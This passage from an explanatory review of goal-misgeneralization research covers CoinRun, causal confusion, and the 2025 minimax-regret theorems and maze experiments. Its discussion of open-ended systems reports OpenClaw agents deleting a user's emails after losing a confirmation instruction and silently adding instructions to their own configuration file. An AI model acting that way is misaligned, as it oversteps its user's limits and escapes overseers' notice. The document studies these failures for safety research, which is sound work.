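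The condition about varied training is too narrow as a general rule, because the failure requires robust capability, and varied training on the task is only one way to get it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of conversations in which a computer works out a sum. Every example had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher coped well with one or three unknowns, but when it had to work out 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. Ten such similar examples could hardly have taught it arithmetic or conversation, so it must already have had those abilities.

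Varied training also helps prevent the failure when it separates the goal from the proxy. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The researchers pointed out that it is difficult to anticipate every kind of variety that will matter. Here, the designers would have had to realize that episode length affected what the agent learned to collect.

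### The same agent, lost and misled

Most of these agents came from environments that researchers had designed to produce the wrong goal, but the agent with the coloured spheres did not. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, presented it as an agent that could learn from others by imitation. The team trained it in what they called an open-ended environment, a simulated landscape with obstacles and uneven ground. The agent earned 1 point for each sphere it visited in the correct order and lost 1 for each wrong one. It was not given the order, and with five spheres a guess had a 1 in 12 chance of being right, so it could score higher by watching a scripted expert that had been given it.

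The expert appeared and disappeared at random during training, which taught the agent both to follow it and to remember the route. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the later journal version, describes a program that gradually widened the range of tasks as long as the agent kept learning well from the expert. This was the kind of training curriculum open-endedness researchers favoured, and it produced an agent that could follow a human player through landscapes it had never seen.

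The team measured success by how much an expert's help raised the agent's score. They averaged the gain when the expert stayed for the whole episode and the gain when it left halfway, each as a fraction of the expert's own score. An agent that could only follow would get about (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and one that also remembered the route would get about 1. Because every expert knew the correct order, an agent that copied its partner whether or not the partner was right could score as well as one that was trying to find that order.

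This agent got stuck when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, but it skilfully followed a guide that went in the wrong order. The network was the same in both tests, so it makes little sense to ask whether the agent was capable in general. The flipped view disrupted its ability to move around, while the bad guide left that ability intact but made following the guide counterproductive.

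The second failure may also have been a lack of skill, because the agent may never have learned to recognize a bad guide. Shah and colleagues argued against this, saying that the agent could observe its past rewards, so in principle it could easily have noticed that it was visiting the wrong spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues offer some support for that argument. They found that an agent trained in a similar way eventually learned to find the order by experiment in a small, empty world with four spheres. That was a separate and easier training run, so it is uncertain whether the agent in the harder landscapes could have done the same.

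The team that built the agent had already noticed that it tended to follow bad guides, and had suggested training it with a wider range of partners. One of its members, Edward Hughes, told Shah and colleagues about the example. Two years later, Hughes led a paper in which he and his co-authors argued that open-endedness is essential for superhuman AI.

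## Researchers who worked in both fields

Hughes was one of several people who connected open-endedness research with the study of goal misgeneralization. The most direct link is Michael Dennis, who led the 2020 paper that introduced UED and co-wrote the 2025 paper that applied it to goal misgeneralization.

Dennis came from a safety research group. He was a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he worked on the 2020 paper. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his adviser was Stuart Russell and he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that studies how to make AI systems safe and beneficial. Russell co-authored the 2020 paper, as did Andrew Critch, who wrote a study of existential risks from AI with David Krueger the same year. Dennis and colleagues received a gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk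 Initiative to fund their work, and Google Research paid for the computing. They also thanked Rohin Shah for discussions. Two years later, Shah led a paper on goal misgeneralization.

By 2024, Dennis had moved to Google DeepMind, where he and Hughes jointly led the paper on open-endedness and superhuman AI. His MATS profile lists him on the company's Open-Endedness team and gives his current interest as safe and controllable open-ended systems.

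Hughes and colleagues named goal misgeneralization as one of the risks of open-ended systems that can act. They expected such risks to become more serious as agents train in broader simulations or continue learning in the real world. Their suggested remedies came from research on exploration, and included preventing agents from trying dangerous actions and penalizing large side effects. In that discussion they did not suggest selecting levels by regret, the remedy proposed in 2025, although one of them, Dennis, had helped to develop the method.

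Robert Kirk began in research on generalisation. He studied at University College London under Tim Rocktäschel and Edward Grefenstette, who had helped to develop PLR and had worked with Dennis on its robust version. Rocktäschel later led the DeepMind team that Dennis joined. Kirk wrote the 2021 survey of generalisation with both supervisors and Amy Zhang. The survey took the reward as given, but on a web page from his student years Kirk listed AI safety and alignment among his interests, along with generalisation in reinforcement learning.

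Kirk went on to write with Krueger about alignment in 2022 and finished his PhD in January 2025. He now works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. MATS lists him as acting lead of the institute's team that stress-tests the alignment of AI models. He kept working with his former supervisors after he took up safety research. ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Kirk, Robert*, includes a 2025 paper with Rocktäschel and Grefenstette on how language models learn to reason.

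The 2025 paper on minimax regret had seven authors. Karim Abdel Sadek, of Berkeley and the University of Amsterdam, and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, of Oxford, contributed equally. The others were Usman Anwar at Cambridge, Hannah Erlebach at University College London, Christian Schroeder de Witt at Oxford, Krueger at Mila and the University of Montreal, and Dennis at Google DeepMind. Krueger was also an author of the 2022 conference version of Langosco and colleagues' paper on goal misgeneralization, though not of the 2021 preprint. The group therefore included someone from the early work in each field.

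Abdel Sadek and colleagues thanked Kirk and Lauro Langosco for discussions, Shah for feedback, and Samuel Coward, who had written about regret-based curricula with Dennis in 2024, for advice on training algorithms. They described earlier UED research as promoting faster learning and more robust capabilities, and presented the prevention of goal misgeneralization as a further use of the same methods.

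These records are good evidence of contact between the fields, but they do not show who first thought of using minimax regret against goal misgeneralization. Co-authorship does not show why someone joined a project, and an acknowledgement may refer to months of discussion or a single conversation. The fields also influenced each other. Safety researchers were among UED's original authors, Dennis later joined an open-endedness team, and Kirk moved from research on generalisation to testing alignment.

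### Ice cream, shorts and sun

Kirk and Krueger's 2022 post was an early attempt to sort the consequences of causal confusion into capability failures and alignment failures. Causal confusion occurs when a model misidentifies which parts of its environment cause which others. They wrote mainly about very large models that learn to make predictions from fixed datasets and then have to make decisions.

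A confused model may make poor predictions in unfamiliar conditions, which is a capability problem. It may also have alignment problems, either competently bringing about changes that do not earn the training reward (goal misgeneralization) or earning reward by interfering with things its designers did not want it to influence. The post originally used "objective misgeneralisation". When a reader pointed out that "goal misgeneralisation" was the usual term, one of the authors agreed to change it, but added that the usual term had not been standard for long.

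Their main example was a person who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the weather is sunny. A model sees the person's clothes and purchases but has no information about the weather. On a sunny day, someone in shorts buys ice cream with a probability of 90%. On other days, the probability is 25%. If q is the share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny, then

P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.9q + 0.25(1 − q)

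The post uses the overall share of sunny days in place of q. The two are equal only if people are just as likely to wear shorts in any weather, but the argument works either way.

Suppose that the data come from two towns, with equal numbers of shorts-wearing days from each.

| Data | Share of shorts-wearing days that are sunny | Probability of ice cream, given shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny town | 80% | 77% |
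| Cloudy town | 20% | 38% |
| Both towns combined | 50% | 57.5% |

Standard training minimizes a model's average error on the data, a principle called empirical risk minimization. Here it leads the model to predict 57.5%, which is too low for the sunny town and too high for the cloudy one. A million more days of data from the same two towns would make the estimate more precise but still wrong for both.

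Kirk and Krueger concluded that more diverse data cannot remove this kind of confusion, even if the data include the place where developers will use the model. To remove it, the whole dataset would need the same share of sunny days as that place, or developers could label each record with its town so that the model could learn a separate probability for each town.

The problem becomes more serious when the model has to act. A model that only predicts ice cream purchases can do fairly well by looking at people's clothes, but one that tries to sell ice cream by persuading people to wear shorts will fail, and might even reduce sales slightly, because people in shorts are cooler.

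This example also shows how hard it can be to sort a failure into one category. One agent may want to sell ice cream but falsely believe that shorts will help. Another may have learned to want people to wear shorts for its own sake. Both would hand out shorts. An observer could tell them apart by letting them learn that sales had not risen and seeing which one changed its approach. One reader raised a more general doubt, pointing out that reinforcement learning separates beliefs from rewards but some other theories of behaviour do not.

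### Is the problem one of capability?

The same reader argued that causal confusion is mostly a capability problem, especially when it comes to the long-term danger from superintelligent AI. The reader said that every system will sometimes generalise badly in a changing world, as people have, for example by putting lead in petrol.

One of the authors replied that the post was about whether training ever-larger models on fixed data would lead to highly general AI at all. The author thought that such an AI, if it existed, would almost by definition not be causally confused. This is a large concession, because it suggests that the problem might disappear as systems become more capable.

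Kirk and Krueger had given a better answer in the post. They thought causal confusion was more likely to stop models from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent. Many powerful capabilities might not require a correct understanding of causes, so ordinary AI research could develop them without fixing the confusion. Even if that research did fix it, the fix might change models so much that earlier alignment work no longer applied.

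The CoinRun agent supports the idea that an agent can be both competent and confused. It had learned to handle monsters and obstacles but not that its reward came from the coin. Not knowing this one fact was enough to misdirect all its other skills. Whether that counts as a capability problem is partly a question of definition, but it did not make the agent clumsy.

### Can a network work out what it cannot see?

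Another objection was that a neural network can infer hidden variables. If shorts, sunscreen and ice cream all become common at the same time, a network may infer a common cause, even if no one specifies that the cause is the sun. The reader compared this with Gregor Mendel, who inferred the existence of inherited factors long before anyone could observe or alter them.

One author answered that a model trained on fixed data could generate many candidate hidden variables but could not identify which were real without location labels or the results of interventions. The author added that Mendel had been able to intervene.

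The objection is strong when the model only has to predict. If sunscreen sales revealed the weather perfectly, the model could give 90% on sunny days and 25% on others and be right in both towns, without knowing what the sun was. The reply is stronger when the model has to act, because it could not learn from the same data whether handing out sunscreen increases ice cream sales.

Other readers thought that language models could learn about causes from text, because people often write about what causes what, and researchers write about how to separate causes from coincidences. One author found it plausible that models would learn to reproduce such explanations, but doubted that they would apply them reliably. The author thought it would be valuable to find out when a model uses the facts it can state.

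Readers also asked whether further training in the new setting would solve the problem. The researchers replied that more training of the same kind might replace one unreliable pattern with another that suited the new data. They thought learning continuously from interaction would be better, but were unsure whether it would be enough.

Interaction would help the ice cream seller, who could hand out shorts and see that sales did not rise, but it does not necessarily help an agent in a game. During the original CoinRun training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could not learn through its own actions that the end was worthless without the coin unless the designers moved it.

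### Why moving the coin helped

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. This is consistent with Kirk and Krueger's argument because the agent could see the coin, so "go to the coin" was a good rule in every level. Once the coin was moved in some training levels, an agent that followed this rule earned more than one that always ran to the right. In the ice cream example, by contrast, no rule based on clothes alone gives the right probability in both towns.

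The authors had stated in the post that their argument applies when missing information prevents a model from reaching zero error in training. To create the same difficulty in CoinRun, the designers would have to make the coin invisible as well as move it. Suppose an invisible coin were at the end of 80% of levels and near the start of the rest. The agent could learn a search route that suited those proportions, but it could not learn to head straight for the coin. If the proportions changed after training, the route might no longer be a good one. The 2025 paper also treats partial views separately, and its main theorems assume that the agent can see the whole level.

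A model may not learn to use the right clue even when that clue is visible. Another reader of the 2022 post pointed out that standard training can fail to correct a misleading pattern even when the data contain exceptions. The reader's example was Waterbirds, an image set in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A classifier trained on it may learn to rely on the background despite the exceptions. One co-author expected larger models and more data to solve most problems of this kind, but not the problem of the hidden sun.

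The two problems call for different remedies. If exceptions are present but rare, a curriculum can search for them and train the agent on them more often. If the cause is hidden, the same approach may only shift the error from some cases to others. In the ice cream example, a program might detect that the model often predicts ice cream on days when nobody buys any, and show it more of those days. The model would then lower its estimate for every day when someone wears shorts, which would improve its predictions in the cloudy town but worsen them in the sunny one.

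### Wrong goals in open-ended systems

Contact between individual researchers did not give the two fields a common vocabulary. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argued that researchers should address the safety of open-ended AI before it is widely deployed. They had circulated a first version in 2025, and in 2026 they still described research combining safety and open-endedness as under-explored and hoped to connect the two communities.

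They worried most that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design. If a system's outputs keep getting harder for an observer to predict, it also gets harder for the observer to predict which ones will be dangerous. They added that it is hard to steer such systems or to trace how they arrived at a particular result.

In their discussion of misalignment, Sheth and colleagues distinguished a badly specified objective from a case in which a system "internalizes goals that diverge from the explicit incentives". They cited the papers by Langosco, Shah and their colleagues for this idea, but did not use the term "goal misgeneralization" in their own discussion. Like Langosco and colleagues, they drew a comparison with human evolution.

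Sheth and colleagues then argued that open-ended AI does not fit the usual account of alignment, because it has no fixed objective to compare the system's behaviour with. Their formal definition instead concerns change over time. An observer at time t estimates how badly each future product of the system will fit human values. A safety check fails if the estimate is at or below an acceptable limit ε for one product but above it for a later one. They acknowledged that this does not follow from the definition of open-endedness alone. The measure also gives each product only one score, so it cannot distinguish a clumsy failure from the skilful pursuit of a wrong goal.

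One of their examples shows why that distinction can matter. An AI agent called OpenClaw was managing a user's email and had been told to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software that shortened its record of the conversation dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. It was still competent at its task, but the deletions are weak evidence that it had learned a wrong goal in training, because the instruction was no longer in its working memory. In another case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

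In the 2020 definition of UED, the levels change but the rule for assigning reward stays the same. Researchers can therefore compare what an agent pursues with what the reward was meant to encourage, however unpredictable the sequence of levels becomes. Hughes and colleagues counted agents trained with such curricula as open-ended, at least while they keep acquiring new abilities, so it is too broad to say that open-ended systems have no fixed objective.

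## Minimax regret restated as a guarantee about goals, 2025

The 2020 definition of UED included the reward function in the environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated the two, defining an environment by its levels, the agent's available actions and their effects, and a goal as any function that assigns rewards to what happens there. This let them attach two goals to the same maze. The true goal, and the only one rewarded in training, is to reach the cheese, while the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner.

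### Levels that can expose a wrong goal

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. On such a level, training never penalizes a mouse for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret above C under the true goal, where C is a fixed number of 0 or more. For small values of C, the mazes fall into the two classes like this:

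| Position of the cheese | What a mouse that is perfect at the proxy goal may do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| In the corner, within reach | Take a shortest route to the cheese | Non-distinguishing |
| In the corner, sealed off | Anything, since no policy earns a reward for either goal | Non-distinguishing |
| Elsewhere, with cheese and corner both within reach | Go to the corner and stay there | Distinguishing |
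| Elsewhere, within reach, but the corner is sealed off | Anything, including avoiding the cheese | Distinguishing |
| Elsewhere, sealed off | Anything, since no policy can get the cheese | Non-distinguishing |

When walls seal off the corner, no mouse can earn anything from the proxy goal, so all mice do equally well at it, whether they avoid the cheese or go to it. The researchers' full name for these levels is therefore "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

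The definitions treat the two goals differently. If the cheese is out of reach and away from the corner, a mouse can be optimal for the true goal without going to the corner. The level is still non-distinguishing, because training there cannot teach the mouse that going to the corner is wrong.

C sets how large a loss has to be before it counts. In the first maze example, the mouse in the empty corner had a regret of 0.83, so that maze is C-distinguishing for any C below 0.83. If C were 0.9, the maze would belong to neither class. With C at 0, every level belongs to one class or the other.

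The researchers then defined a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift. A share α of the levels in training is C-distinguishing, and in deployment the share rises to β. The remaining levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because training hardly ever penalizes the proxy and the two goals nearly always conflict in deployment. In the original CoinRun training, α was 0 because the coin was always at the end of the level.

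### Why a high average return is not enough

Training rarely finds the very best policy. The researchers therefore modelled ordinary training as finding some policy whose average return is within a small margin ε of the best, and they scaled both goals so that every return lies between 0 and 1. They proved that if α is no larger than ε, at least one of these nearly optimal policies is perfectly optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, while its average return for the true goal there is more than βC below the best. The proof has three steps:

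1. Build the policy level by level. On each C-distinguishing level, have it copy a policy that is optimal for the proxy and has a regret above C. The definition ensures that there is one. On every other level, have it copy any policy that is optimal for the proxy.
2. Add up its losses in training. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, because a policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal there. On distinguishing levels it loses at most 1. Its average loss is therefore at most (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α, which is no more than ε.
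3. Add up its losses in deployment. It again loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C on each distinguishing one. Its average loss is therefore more than βC.

Suppose that α is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and β is 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the mouse can always reach the cheese and that rewards are not discounted, so getting the cheese is worth 1 however long it takes.

| Mouse | Average return in training | Average return in deployment | Worst-case regret |
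|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Gets stuck unless the cheese is in the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |

All three mice are within 0.02 of the best average return in training, so the theorem shows that training can produce a mouse that seeks the corner, but not that it will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they did not model inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that score about as well. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post summarizing a discussion at a summer school on AI alignment, asks which of the goals compatible with an agent's training behaviour the agent will adopt, and whether training inherently favours simple ones. The experiments with yellow gems and red lines suggest that the answer can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed.

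The result also depends on imperfect training. If ε were 0, even one distinguishing level in a million would rule out the corner-seeking mouse, because it would score slightly below the optimum. An α above ε does not remove the danger. At α = 0.04, a mouse that always went to the corner would average 0.96 and no longer count as nearly optimal, but one that went there in only half of the distinguishing levels would average 0.98, which is still within the margin. If deployment consisted entirely of levels from that half, this mouse would also get 0.

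### Why a small worst-case regret is enough

The other theorem concerns minimax regret, the rule that Dennis and colleagues had taken from Savage. A policy is ε-approximately optimal by this rule if its worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The worst case covers mixtures of levels as well as single levels, but this makes no difference to the number, since an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that every such policy is within ε of the best average return on any deployment distribution over the same levels. The argument runs as follows:

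1. Some policy has no regret anywhere. The agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can follow the best strategy for level 1 when it is in level 1, the best strategy for level 2 when it is in level 2, and so on.
2. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0, so an ε-approximate minimax regret policy has a regret of at most ε on every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most ε under any distribution of levels.
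4. Because one policy is best on every level at once, average regret equals the gap between the policy's average return and the best average return. The policy is therefore within ε of the best.

The last line of the published proof relies on the fact that, for each distribution taken separately, some policy has no regret. The proof needs a slightly stronger fact, that a single policy has no regret under every distribution. The researchers construct such a policy in an appendix, so the theorem holds.

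In the example, ε is 0.02, so a minimax regret policy must average at least 0.98 in deployment. The corner-seeking mouse doesn't qualify because its worst-case regret is 1. A margin of 0.02 lets a mouse trained to maximize average return fail completely on 2% of levels, whereas a mouse trained to minimize worst-case regret can lose no more than 0.02 on any level, however rare.

This comparison is too favorable to minimax regret in one respect. A worst-case regret of 0.02 is a much more demanding target than an average loss of 0.02, since any policy that meets the first also meets the second. The theorems describe what follows once training has come within ε of its objective, but they do not show that training can get equally close to both objectives.

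The guarantee also limits only how much the agent loses. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that takes a two-step detour loses at most 0.02. A mouse that visited the corner before going to the cheese, whenever doing so added at most two steps, would satisfy the guarantee while still seeking out the corner.

If the agent sees only part of the level, the first step of the proof can fail, because two levels that look the same may have no single policy that is best on both. The researchers proved a weaker bound for that case, and noted that an objective like the one proposed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) could address the weakness.

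### A proof that does not depend on the proxy

The formal statement of the regret theorem lists a true goal, a proxy goal, both distributions and the numbers α, β and C, but the proof uses only the true goal, the deployment distribution and ε. The same four steps would prove the theorem without the proxy goal or the classification of levels in its statement.

The guarantee therefore rules out both the mouse that gets stuck and the mouse that goes to the corner, because each has a worst-case regret of 1. Suppose that the hard levels in the three-level example from 2020 are mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and that policy 1 always runs to the corner. Its average return is still 0.95 and its worst regret is still 1, but it now scores 0 on those levels because it has the wrong goal instead of because it lacks skill.

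Unlike the 2020 theorem on success and failure, the 2025 theorem does not need a wide gap between the two outcomes. It assumes that the agent sees the whole level, and it limits the loss of return rather than guaranteeing success. It is a cleaner result about robustness in general. Most of what is specific to goals is in the classification of levels and the theorem about average return, where the proxy goal identifies a particular nearly optimal policy that is competent at the wrong thing.

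The researchers also proved the converse of the regret theorem, so a policy is within ε of the best average return under every possible distribution of levels if and only if it is an ε-approximate minimax regret policy. The converse holds because a policy that is within ε of the best under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε. No policy has a worst-case regret below 0, so this one is within ε of the minimum.

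They concluded that minimax regret is the right training objective for anyone who wants to be certain they can identify every policy that never misgeneralizes. The corollary supports a weaker conclusion about methods. If the cheese were equally likely to be on any square, ordinary training on average return might produce a mouse that could cope with every shift. That mouse would count as a minimax regret policy even though no adversary had helped to train it. The corollary also requires robustness to every shift, whereas a developer who knew that the cheese would always be somewhere along the top wall could accept less robustness.

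### When the adversary falls short

Real adversaries do not find the worst levels exactly, which weakens the guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that if the adversary always finds levels on which the agent's regret is within η of its worst-case regret, a policy whose regret is within ε of the minimum against that adversary is within ε + η of the best average return in deployment. If ε is 0.02, η is 0.05 and the best average return is 1, the mouse would average at least 0.93.

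Now suppose that the adversary can build any arrangement of walls but cannot move the cheese out of the corner. It finds no regret for the corner-seeking mouse, although the true worst-case regret is 1. The shortfall η is therefore 1, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 1.02, which rules out nothing when returns lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee is useful only if the adversary can reach levels where the goals conflict.

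The researchers expected that need to become easier to meet, because more capable AI systems should also make more capable adversaries, which would be better at finding or building rare, high-regret levels. On this view, protection against wrong goals would improve along with the abilities that make them dangerous. But a better adversary does not help if the reward is wrong on the levels it finds.

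### A correct reward on rare levels

The theorems assume that the reward matches the designers' intention even on distinguishing levels. Research on misleading patterns in supervised learning makes a similar assumption, for example that an image of a water bird is labeled correctly even when the background is land. The researchers acknowledged that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases, which designers are least likely to have checked.

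Suppose a developer wants the mouse to find cheese but writes code that rewards it for reaching the top-left square, because the cheese has always been there. The regret theorem then applies to the coded goal, so it guarantees that a successfully trained mouse will go to that corner in every maze where it can. This is goal misspecification, and no method of selecting levels can correct it.

Small errors in the coded goal are less serious. If the code never misstates a policy's return by more than κ on any level, a policy within ε of the best for the coded goal is within ε + 2κ of the best for the intended one. The bound includes 2κ because the code may overrate the agent's policy by κ and underrate the best policy by the same amount. With ε at 0.02 and κ at 0.05, regret on the intended goal could reach 0.12.

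A large reward error on a few levels is worse for regret-based training than for ordinary training. Suppose that in one maze out of 10,000 the cheese is sealed off, and a bug gives a reward of 1 for touching a particular wall. Under domain randomization, learning to touch that wall would raise the mouse's average return by only 0.0001, so the mouse might never learn to. An adversary that could measure regret accurately would find a regret of 1 in those mazes and select them until the mouse learned to touch the wall. The adversary's focus on rare levels, which can correct a wrong goal, can also teach the agent to exploit a rare mistake in the reward.

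Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggested that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare, distinguishing levels and look for ways to encourage safe behaviour there anyway. Such a method would need a new theorem, because regret has no single value when the goal is uncertain.

### Can world models supply the levels?

The guarantee applies even if nobody knows in advance what the proxy goal is or which levels are distinguishing, but the training program must be able to produce distinguishing levels. The researchers argued that developers can already train agents in a very wide range of situations, using simulators and world models. A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can practise in the predicted environment. One of the models they cited was Genie, a 2024 generator of interactive environments whose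 authors included Dennis and Hughes.

A test of robots gives the best evidence that such models can produce situations in which a familiar habit conflicts with the task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects to a picture of a robot's table. Veo, a video model, then generated the matching views from the robot's other cameras and predicted what the cameras would show as the robot moved. In one scene, the team changed the instruction from putting a banana in a bowl to putting a pink brush there, but the robot approached the banana. In the videos of their strongest policy, the team found that a significant portion of the failures with new objects happened because the robot turned to a more familiar object.

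The team rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could with real objects. They compared four kinds of change for the same policy: a new background, a small distracting toy, a large one and a new object to handle. Simulated and real success rates correlated at 0.86, though the simulated rates were lower. The video model was therefore realistic enough to show which changes would hurt performance most.

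Reaching for the banana looks like a competent movement towards the wrong object, but the robot may have failed to connect the words "pink brush" with the brush on the table, which would be a lack of skill. The team used these scenes to test policies that had finished training. In their tests on familiar scenes, people watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. An agent training on millions of generated scenes would need an automatic reward instead.

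*Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trained agents inside a world model. The researchers collected recordings of play from seven Procgen games, trained one network to predict the next image and another to predict rewards and the ends of episodes, and then let an agent practise in the simulation these networks produced. They used PLR to choose which starting situations to replay. Agents trained only in this simulation did better on unseen levels of the real games than agents trained with the leading earlier methods.

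The world model and the reward network learned from the same recordings, and every imagined episode began in a recorded situation. If the recordings came from CoinRun with the coin always at the end, the world model's training data would contain no examples of a coin anywhere else. The reward network could also fit its data perfectly by predicting reward for reaching the end of the level. The training reward would then include the proxy goal, and pursuing that goal would be correct by the only measure available. An adversary that selected episodes by regret could not correct this, because it would calculate regret from the same mistaken reward.

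*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presented Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only recorded data. It learned by practising inside its own world model. This is strong evidence that agents can learn long, difficult skills inside world models, but not that world models can generate situations missing from their recordings.

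Models trained on much wider data may be better at that. Google DeepMind announced *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. It generates worlds from written descriptions, and users can add characters or change the weather while a world is running. In principle, a training program could use the same controls to generate a world in which the goal is far from its usual landmark. Google opened the model to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

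DeepMind says Genie 4 could in future create worlds in which agents learn new skills, but it also lists several limits. A world lasts only a few minutes, interactions between several agents are hard to simulate accurately, and objects can change or drift over time. Drifting objects make regret particularly hard to measure. If the cheese disappears while the mouse is behind a wall, the level and its best possible return have both changed. Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, added that the demonstrations do not show that a robot trained in these worlds would do as well outside them.

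According to *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk about the model's previous version, that version made it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments". An unlimited supply of environments is not enough for the theorem to apply, because a generator could produce endless new landscapes and still put the coin at the end of every one.

Developers can also have AI models write levels as programs, as in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*. A program can track the exact position of each object and calculate the reward from those positions, but errors in the code can still make the reward wrong. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents based on language models, in which a system called DreamGym invents tasks to challenge the agent's current policy.

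Minimax regret cannot help if developers cannot produce any distinguishing levels before deployment. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues pointed to methods that let an agent recognize an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. The difficulty does not arise in their own mazes, because a program can move the cheese by changing its coordinates, and the reward for reaching it is exactly what the designers intended.

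## Maze experiments with regret-based curricula, 2025

The theorems describe training that comes close to its objective, which existing UED methods may not do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested domain randomization and two regret-based methods in simulated mazes. They made the distinguishing levels increasingly rare in training and recorded when each method began to produce agents with the wrong goal.

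### Three tasks with known proxies

All three tasks use a 13-by-13 grid with random walls and a limit of 128 steps. They are based on the Procgen games that Langosco and colleagues had adapted. Two of the underlying ideas date from 2019, when Evan Hubinger suggested a maze with a misleading location and Matthew Barnett suggested one with keys and chests.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
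|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish on the same random square | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first never gets the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs only three of the 10 keys on a distinguishing level, and fetching the others delays getting to the chests. How much this delay matters depends on the layout, so the two classes are only approximate in this task.

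The discount factor was 0.999, so a reward on the last possible step is still worth 0.88. In the two cheese tasks, the average return is therefore close to the share of mazes in which the mouse gets the cheese. In Keys and Chests, the mouse loses much return only if it leaves chests unopened.

The researchers trained agents on mixtures of the two kinds of level. The share of distinguishing levels, α, ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, walls seal off the cheese in about 7% of these levels, so even a perfect agent cannot average 1. The agents trained at α = 1 show roughly the best achievable average.

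### Two regret-based methods and two estimates of regret

Domain randomization drew new levels from the mixture throughout training. Robust PLR and ACCEL drew from the same mixture, but their agents learned only from a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. ACCEL also made 12 random edits to each replayed level. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting square, but could not move the cheese or dish or change the number of keys and chests.

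Both methods needed an estimate of regret, and the researchers tried two. The first, similar to robust PLR's estimate, subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from the best return so far on that level. The second used the exact optimal return instead of the best return so far. In the cheese tasks, the optimum was calculated from the length of the shortest path, which a standard graph algorithm found. In Keys and Chests, a program compared 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. The exact version stood in for better estimators than researchers have now.

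Every agent learned from 200 million steps in the cheese tasks and 400 million in Keys and Chests. The regret-based methods used more computing time because they also had the agent play levels just to score them. A run in a cheese task took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor with these methods, compared with 40 minutes with domain randomization.

### How rare the distinguishing levels could become

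Agents trained with domain randomization did badly on the test levels unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training levels in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. At 256 levels per batch, 200 million training steps cover about 1.6 million mazes. With a 1% share (α = 0.01), an agent in Cheese in the Corner therefore saw about 16,000 mazes with the cheese on a random square and still tended to go to the corner. In CoinRun, a share of 2% had been enough.

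The regret-based methods usually worked at smaller shares. In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate worked at 1%, and some worked below that. ACCEL with exact regret did best, working at every positive α in all three tasks.

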